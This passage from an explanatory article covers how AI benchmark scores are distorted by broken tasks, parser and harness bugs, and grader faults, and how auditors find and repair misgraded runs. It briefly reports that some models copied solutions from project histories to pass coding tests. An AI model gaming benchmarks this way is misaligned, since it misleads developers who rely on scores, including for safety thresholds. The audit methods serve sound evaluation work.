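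Models can score above 70% by passing broken tasks. The best recorded pass rate rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months, and 80.3% is about 587 tasks. A model that passed every sound task would still need to pass at least 56 broken ones to reach that total, or 105 by the engineers' count. Weak tests could explain some of these passes, and memorised or copied solutions could explain others, since a copy of the original code satisfies even an unreasonable test. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis had already dropped SWE-Bench Pro because some models copied solutions from the projects' histories.

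The correction formula also fails for SWE-Bench Pro. VentureBeat's *DeepSWE blows up the AI coding leaderboard, crowns GPT-5.5* reports that an audit by Datacurve, which built a rival benchmark, found that SWE-Bench Pro rejected 24% of correct solutions and accepted 8.5% of wrong ones. With these rates, the formula corrects a score of 80.3% to an impossible 106%. Datacurve's sample had only 30 tasks, and its error rates clearly don't apply to the model with the highest score. The percentages may also be shares of all runs, in which case the corrected score would be about 96%. Under either reading, they are not a sound basis for adjusting the leaderboard.

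Grading errors can lead a developer to apply too few safeguards or too many. Suppose a developer requires stronger safeguards once a model succeeds in 75% of runs on a test of a dangerous skill. Model A from the earlier example actually succeeds in 80%, but its recorded 68% would keep it below the threshold. False successes could instead trigger safeguards that the model doesn't need. A benchmark with both kinds of error can also misrepresent the pace of progress, which developers use to judge how soon they will need new safeguards. OpenAI warns that flawed evaluations can misrepresent safety cases, the evidence-based arguments that a system is safe enough to use.

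Parsing failures can distort tests of a model's behaviour as well as its ability. If a harness can't parse a dangerous command, the command isn't carried out and the model can look safe. When Zhu and colleagues moved Agent-SafetyBench to their shared harness, the share of interactions scored as safe fell by 10.2 points for Llama-3.1-70B, to 21.0%, and by 14.4 points for Qwen2.5-72B, to 22.9%. They suggest that the new harness carried out more of the models' actions, including unsafe ones that parsing failures may previously have blocked.

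## Finding and repairing misgraded runs

A wrong score looks like any other score, so finding misgraded runs requires checking the code and the stored games. Kaggle advises reviewers to start with the game engine, because it determines who wins, and to distrust documentation, earlier reviews and the description of the rules in the harness. The first two checks below need only the code, while the other three need replays.

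### The audit, step by step

The first step is to test the parser on responses that a person would understand at once. Kaggle's guide lists eleven, including an answer that the model revises halfway through, a move with a stray full stop (" e5. "), a copy of the board followed by a move, an impossible move ("z99") and a refusal. When the parser fails, it will either be unable to read the response or read it as the wrong move. The second kind of failure matters more because it never triggers a retry.

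It also helps to plant a few bugs and see whether the tests catch them. Chen (2026), in *When Agent Evaluation Becomes Unreliable*, did this for graders based on τ-bench, the customer-service benchmark. Chen planted 21 faults in each of three test set-ups and ran eight checks, some of which used cases with a known correct verdict. The checks caught 56 of the 63 faults and flagged nothing in the unaltered code. None of them caught a grader that matched numbers too leniently.

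The next step is to print the prompt for several positions and check every claim in it against the engine. In dark hex, Kaggle's reviewers found that the prompt allowed players to choose any cell except those holding their own stones, but the engine also ruled out cells where the player had already discovered an opposing stone. A model that followed the prompt could waste its retries on illegal moves. In Lines of Action, players were told that draws were impossible, yet 282 of 5,164 games (5.5%) ended in a draw by repetition. A reviewer can test coordinate claims by playing a move whose correct place on the board is obvious and seeing where it lands.

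An auditor can use replays to compare the move the model stated with the move the harness submitted. In dark hex, this comparison exposed the false rule, the parser that took the first coordinate, and the board header that the parser read as a move. Kaggle warns that a mismatch can also mean the stored response came from a different call to the model. By default, its replays keep only the final successful response on each turn, so they omit any correct move that the harness rejected before a successful retry.

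The agent's list of actions may be unreliable too. Liu (2026), in *Silent Instrument Errors Reorder Agent Leaderboards*, examined 2,334 τ-bench airline runs archived by Kapoor and colleagues' Holistic Agent Leaderboard (HAL). In 68% of them, the list included actions that the grader had performed while checking the run. In 58 records, the agent had called no tools, but the list contained the complete reference solution. The comparison should therefore start from the model's raw responses.

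Someone then has to read a sample of failures. *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks* (Mohl, Gardner-Challis et al., 2026) calculates how many transcripts this takes. If human readers catch a fault 80% of the time and find no cases of it in about 75 randomly chosen transcripts, they can be 95% confident that fewer than 5% of transcripts have it. An automated reader that catches the fault only half the time needs about 120 transcripts, and people must confirm anything it flags.

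The sample should include recorded successes. *Agentic Reward Modeling* (2026) reports a check of Claude Sonnet 4.5's runs on OSWorld-Verified, the revised desktop benchmark. Reviewers read every recorded success and found no false ones. Two annotators then read the failures. One identified 37 false failures and the other 35, with 34 in common. In one of the benchmark's false failures, the agent had added a spreadsheet column at position D, but the checker looked only at column C.

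The last step is to fix the parser, run it on every stored response and count the moves that change. Kaggle says a bug that affects one turn in 40,000 is real but probably not urgent, while one that affects 5% of turns is urgent. It also tells reviewers to report how often a bug occurred separately from how many results it changed, because they often can't tell from the logs how many results changed.

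### A swapped-axis bug

In an invented game on a 9-by-9 board, the first player to get five stones in a row wins. The prompt shows the board and gives the move format as `[column, row]`, counting from 1 at the top left, but the harness reads the first number as the row.

The parser passes all its tests, because it extracts the right two numbers every time. The auditor then sends `[1, 3]` through the whole harness on an empty board and prints the result. These are the top-left corners of the board the prompt promises and the board the environment returns:

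```
   Expected            Observed
   1 2 3 4             1 2 3 4
1  . . . .          1  . . X .
2  . . . .          2  . . . .
3  X . . .          3  . . . .
```

The pair (1,3) lands on a different cell under each of the sixteen readings described earlier, so this one stone is enough to show that the axes are swapped. A test with `[5, 5]` or `[3, 3]` would have passed despite the swap.

The stated and submitted moves match as text, as with the reversed rows in noughts and crosses, so the auditor has to compare the stated coordinates with the cell that changed on the board. If a stored game has 45 moves spread evenly over the board, about 40 will land on the mirror image of the stated cell, and the other five will match because they lie on the diagonal.

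Reading a few lost games shows what the bug did. A model might write that it must block at `[2, 7]`, but the stone appears on the far side of the board and the opponent completes a row. Running the corrected harness code on the stored responses then identifies the first move the harness misplaced in each game. This is often the model's second move, because the harness correctly places an opening stone played in the centre.

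The same bug could be harmless under a different prompt. If the models saw only a list of moves as the players had written them, and never the board, both players would be playing a consistent mirror image of the game. Reflection preserves five in a row, so the right player would still win. An auditor therefore has to check the code against what the model saw.

### Automated auditing of benchmark code

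*Who Guards the Benchmarks?* (Tu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents BenchGuard, a tool that uses language models to look for such contradictions. BenchGuard gives a model each task's instructions, reference solution, checking script and environment settings. The model works through them in order, cites the relevant lines of code and merges findings that a single fix would resolve. It also rates its confidence in each finding, and BenchGuard drops any rated below 0.3.

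In ScienceAgentBench, a set of 102 data-analysis tasks, BenchGuard found 12 defects that the benchmark's authors confirmed. One task asked for a list of drugs in SMILES, a text notation for molecules, but the checking script searched for drug names such as "Foscarnet". An agent that followed the instructions would have failed, and several rounds of human review had missed the error.

BIXBench, a bioinformatics benchmark, provides a more independent test because experts had already revised 17 of the 50 tasks that Tu and colleagues audited. Those revisions covered 24 issues. Five models together identified 20 of them exactly (83.3%), while the best single model identified 13 (54.2%). The audit cost less than $15 and took under 12 minutes.

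Tu and colleagues don't report a true false-alarm rate, because a finding that the experts missed may still be correct, but their counts allow a rough estimate. The five models produced 383 findings, counting duplicates, and 111 matched an expert's revision at least partly. Tu and colleagues sorted the other 272 by hand and judged 24 to be strong possible defects. These 24 covered five distinct problems, including a normaliser that removed the minus sign from answers.

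The other 248 findings, about 65% of the total, pointed to no likely scoring error. Of these, 44 were reasonable requests for clarification that made no difference to scoring. The rest were mostly generic warnings, objections to defensible scientific choices, or requests for information that the harness already supplied. 65% is a high rate, but sorting the findings took less than an hour.

BenchGuard could in principle detect that a prompt numbers rows from the top while the code numbers them from the bottom. But Tu and colleagues have not tested it on interactive tools, websites or desktops, and their results provide little evidence about games.

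In *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models*, Wang, Bianchi and colleagues (2026) had a coding agent inspect benchmarks' files. Across 168 benchmarks and 34,285 tasks, it flagged major problems in 25.7% of tasks. They checked its accuracy on Terminal-Bench 2, a benchmark of command-line tasks whose maintainers had independently proposed fixes for 21 issues. The agent found 14 of these issues, and 58.3% of its findings on those tasks matched a fix exactly. The maintainers' list was incomplete, so some of the unmatched findings were probably right. Wang and colleagues also reviewed 11 findings on other tasks by hand and judged 8 fully correct.

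These small samples suggest that between a quarter and two-fifths of the agent's findings are wrong or imprecise, so the 25.7% is better treated as a set of candidates to check than as a defect rate. Removing the flagged tasks raised average performance by 9.9% on SWE-bench Verified and 9.6% on Terminal-Bench 2. That doesn't confirm the flags, because removing hard tasks mistaken for broken ones would also raise the average.

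### Automated transcript analysis

Mohl and colleagues wrote prompts, which they call scanners, to search transcripts of agents' runs for four problems: access to the answer, broken tools, tasks that an agent could pass by guessing, and unclear answer formats. GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 rated each transcript from 0 to 3, and a rating of 2 or more counted as a flag. People then checked a sample of flagged and unflagged transcripts.

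The answer-format scanner is the most relevant to false failures. Mohl and colleagues ran it on 895 transcripts and checked 163 of them. The table gives their estimates for the full set.

| Scanner model | Flawed transcripts flagged | Sound transcripts flagged | Share of flags that were wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 25% | 3% | 63% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 45% | 11% | 69% |
| Either model | 61% | 13% | 70% |

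GPT-5.4 flagged only 3% of sound transcripts, but most of its flags were wrong because flawed transcripts were rare. The estimates are imprecise, and GPT-5.4's true detection rate could plausibly be anywhere from 13% to 51%. The reviewers could also see the scanners' output, which may have made them more likely to agree with it. The tool-failure scanner did worse, with 84% of GPT-5.4's flags and 88% of Claude's proving wrong.

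Even so, the scanners found real problems. One task in CORE-Bench, the benchmark of reproducing scientific results, asked for the colour of a line. The checker accepted "blue" but rejected "light blue" and the numerical code for a matching colour. Other tasks didn't say how many significant digits to report.

In a transcript from CVE-Bench, a hacking benchmark, a schema misled the agent. The agent had to send a stolen file as `{'file_path': 'file_content'}`. It first used "file_path" as a literal field name, then replaced it with the file's actual path, "/tmp/secret", and the benchmark reported success. GPT-5.4 rated this a clear violation, while the human reviewer rated it only a potential one.

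Transcript scanners can't inspect the scoring code or the environment. In the swapped-axis game, a scanner could detect the fault only from the stone's wrong position on the next board. Scanners can also misunderstand an unfamiliar format. On τ²-bench, GPT-5.4 mistook ordinary replies from a simulated customer for leaked answers, although Claude did not. Code auditing and transcript analysis catch different faults, and people need to check the findings of both.

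### What regrading can recover

What an auditor can recover depends on whether the error came after the model's last action or while the run was still going.

| What went wrong | Repair | What it recovers |
|---|---|---|
| The grader misread a final answer | Grade the stored answer again | The correct verdict |
| The grader did not run, or checked the wrong state | Repeat the stored actions in a clean environment and grade the result | The correct verdict, if the tools return the same output |
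| The harness played a different move | Restart from the position before that move | A new result |
| The harness rejected a correct move | Restart from that position, if the record includes the rejected answer | A new result |
| A limit cut off the response before the answer | Run the model again with a higher limit | A new result |

Epoch AI's one-move puzzles belong in the first row, because each run ends with the model's answer. A HAL case that Liu examined belongs in the second. HAL had run nine models on τ-bench's airline tasks with two harnesses, one written for the benchmark and one for general use. On the 41 tasks that involved the database, scores were 13 points lower with the general harness.

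The cause was that the general harness often stopped without formally closing the conversation, which τ-bench requires before it grades a run. The benchmark graded 98% of the specialised harness's runs but only 51% of the general one's, and HAL recorded the ungraded runs as failures. Liu replayed the agents' stored actions in the original environment and applied the original grading rule. This raised the general harness's score from 30% to 43% and closed the gap without any new model calls.

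Most of that gain came from tasks that an agent can pass by leaving the database unchanged, so some of the new passes may not reflect much skill. On tasks that required a change, the score rose from 28% to 33%. In all 23 of the new passes on those tasks, the agent made the required change itself.

Regrading can also introduce errors. τ²-bench has a command for grading old runs with new code, and Liu found that it reduced the scores of four telecom files by 59 to 82 points. The command didn't recognise the agent's name in those files, so it rebuilt the environment without the customer's tools, but it still printed a score for each file. A similar file with a recognised agent name kept its original score. It is sensible to test a new grader on runs like that one, whose scores shouldn't change, before trusting it on the rest.

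If a game continued from the wrong move, an auditor should restart it several times, because the result could vary between replays. If the developer has withdrawn or changed the model, the auditor may have to leave the game unscored. A chess engine could still rate the move the model originally chose, which would preserve some evidence of how well the model was playing.

### Repairs that go only one way

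Correcting only the failures that look wrong can make a score less accurate. In the earlier example of errors that cancel out, the recorded score of 50% was correct. If reviewers fixed all the false failures but never checked the passes, the score would rise to 55%.

Chen's study shows that an audit of failed runs can miss many grading errors. Chen's harness graded each run after the session had ended. By then, τ-bench's own grading function had left the reference solution in the database, so the harness was often comparing the reference solution with itself. When Chen replayed the stored actions from 4,320 runs in a clean database, the success rate fell from 94.3% to 65.5%. Individual agents dropped by 24 to 34 percentage points, and a different agent ranked first. Reading all of the roughly 250 runs originally graded as failures would not have revealed the false passes.

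Replaying only the suspicious games causes a similar bias. If a model has an even chance of winning and only its losses are replayed, it will win about half of the replays and finish with a win rate of about 75%, even if the original bug had no effect. The fair approach is to replay every game the bug occurred in, including those the model won.

The same repair should apply to every model. *ELT-Bench-Verified* (2026), a corrected benchmark of data-engineering tasks, reports that two agents each scored 32.51%, one of them up from 22.66% on the original. Testing a second agent makes it less likely that the corrections only suit the first. But the revision also removed reference data that no agent could have matched, so only part of the increase came from answers that the old checker had wrongly rejected.

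Model-based readers make one-sided repairs easy. MedVision's reader never overrides the regex, so it can't spoil a published result, but it also can't correct a wrong number that the regex extracted. MedVision partly addresses this by running the reader on every response and reporting how often it agrees with the regex. MedVision separately counts the roughly 0.4% of all responses where the regex found no answer and the reader's output was also unusable.

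Before using a reader to change a ranking, an auditor should also measure the reader's errors separately for each model, on both passes and failures.

### Preventing misreadings

Most coordinate errors are easier to prevent than to repair. Named fields, as in `{"row": 3, "column": 1}`, remove ambiguity about the order of the axes, which reduces the sixteen possible readings to eight. The prompt still has to specify where the numbering starts and which way it runs. ARC Prize does this for its grids in a single line.

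An example makes the convention harder to misunderstand. For the 9-by-9 game, the prompt could say that the leftmost cell of the third row is `{"row": 3, "column": 1}`. The example should avoid the diagonals and the middle row and column, where some wrong readings still give the right cell. A screen task needs its own example, such as the coordinates of the image's bottom-right corner, to make the scale clear. Ideally, the harness would generate these examples with the same code it uses to interpret moves, so that any error in that code would be visible in the prompt.

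Kaggle warns against putting a description and an example in the same field, as in `{"move": "<notation>, e.g. 24/23 24/22"}`, because a model may copy the whole string. It recommends a plain placeholder followed by a separate example.

The harness can also show the model how it interpreted each move. The next prompt might begin "You played row 3, column 1" and mark that stone on the board, or show the last click on the new screenshot. The model can't take the move back, but it can adapt, and anyone who reads the replay will see the mistake. Asking the model to confirm each move would prevent the error, but it would also double the number of calls and give the model a second chance to think, which changes what the benchmark measures.

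A round-trip test checks the conversion code automatically. It takes each legal move in a position, writes it in the prompt's notation, parses the result and checks that the same move comes back. This catches normalisation rules that merge two legal moves. It won't catch swapped axes if the code swaps them both when writing and when parsing, because the two errors cancel out, so at least one test has to compare a move with a board that a person has checked.

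Harnesses should store every attempt, including rejected ones, and count parse failures, illegal moves and default moves separately. Liu recommends publishing the share of runs that the benchmark graded and labelling each recorded action with who performed it. Publishing that share would have exposed the HAL problem immediately, because readers would have seen 98% next to 51%.

Each score also needs a record of the prompt, parser and grader versions that produced it. MedVision attaches a fingerprint of the exact prompt to every answer its reader extracts, and its software will not combine answers with different fingerprints. Without this record, a leaderboard can mix scores from different graders. When τ²-bench changed the criteria for 14 of its 50 airline tasks, regrading 800 old runs reversed 77 verdicts, some from pass to fail and others from fail to pass. Even a correct, announced fix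 to its banking tasks moved one Gemini model from ninth place to a tie for fifth.

Liu therefore suggests publishing a list of every verdict that changes when a grader is revised. HAL's maintainers confirmed Liu's findings within five weeks and added warnings to the leaderboard. As of early November 2026, the leaderboard still showed the old scores beside the warnings.
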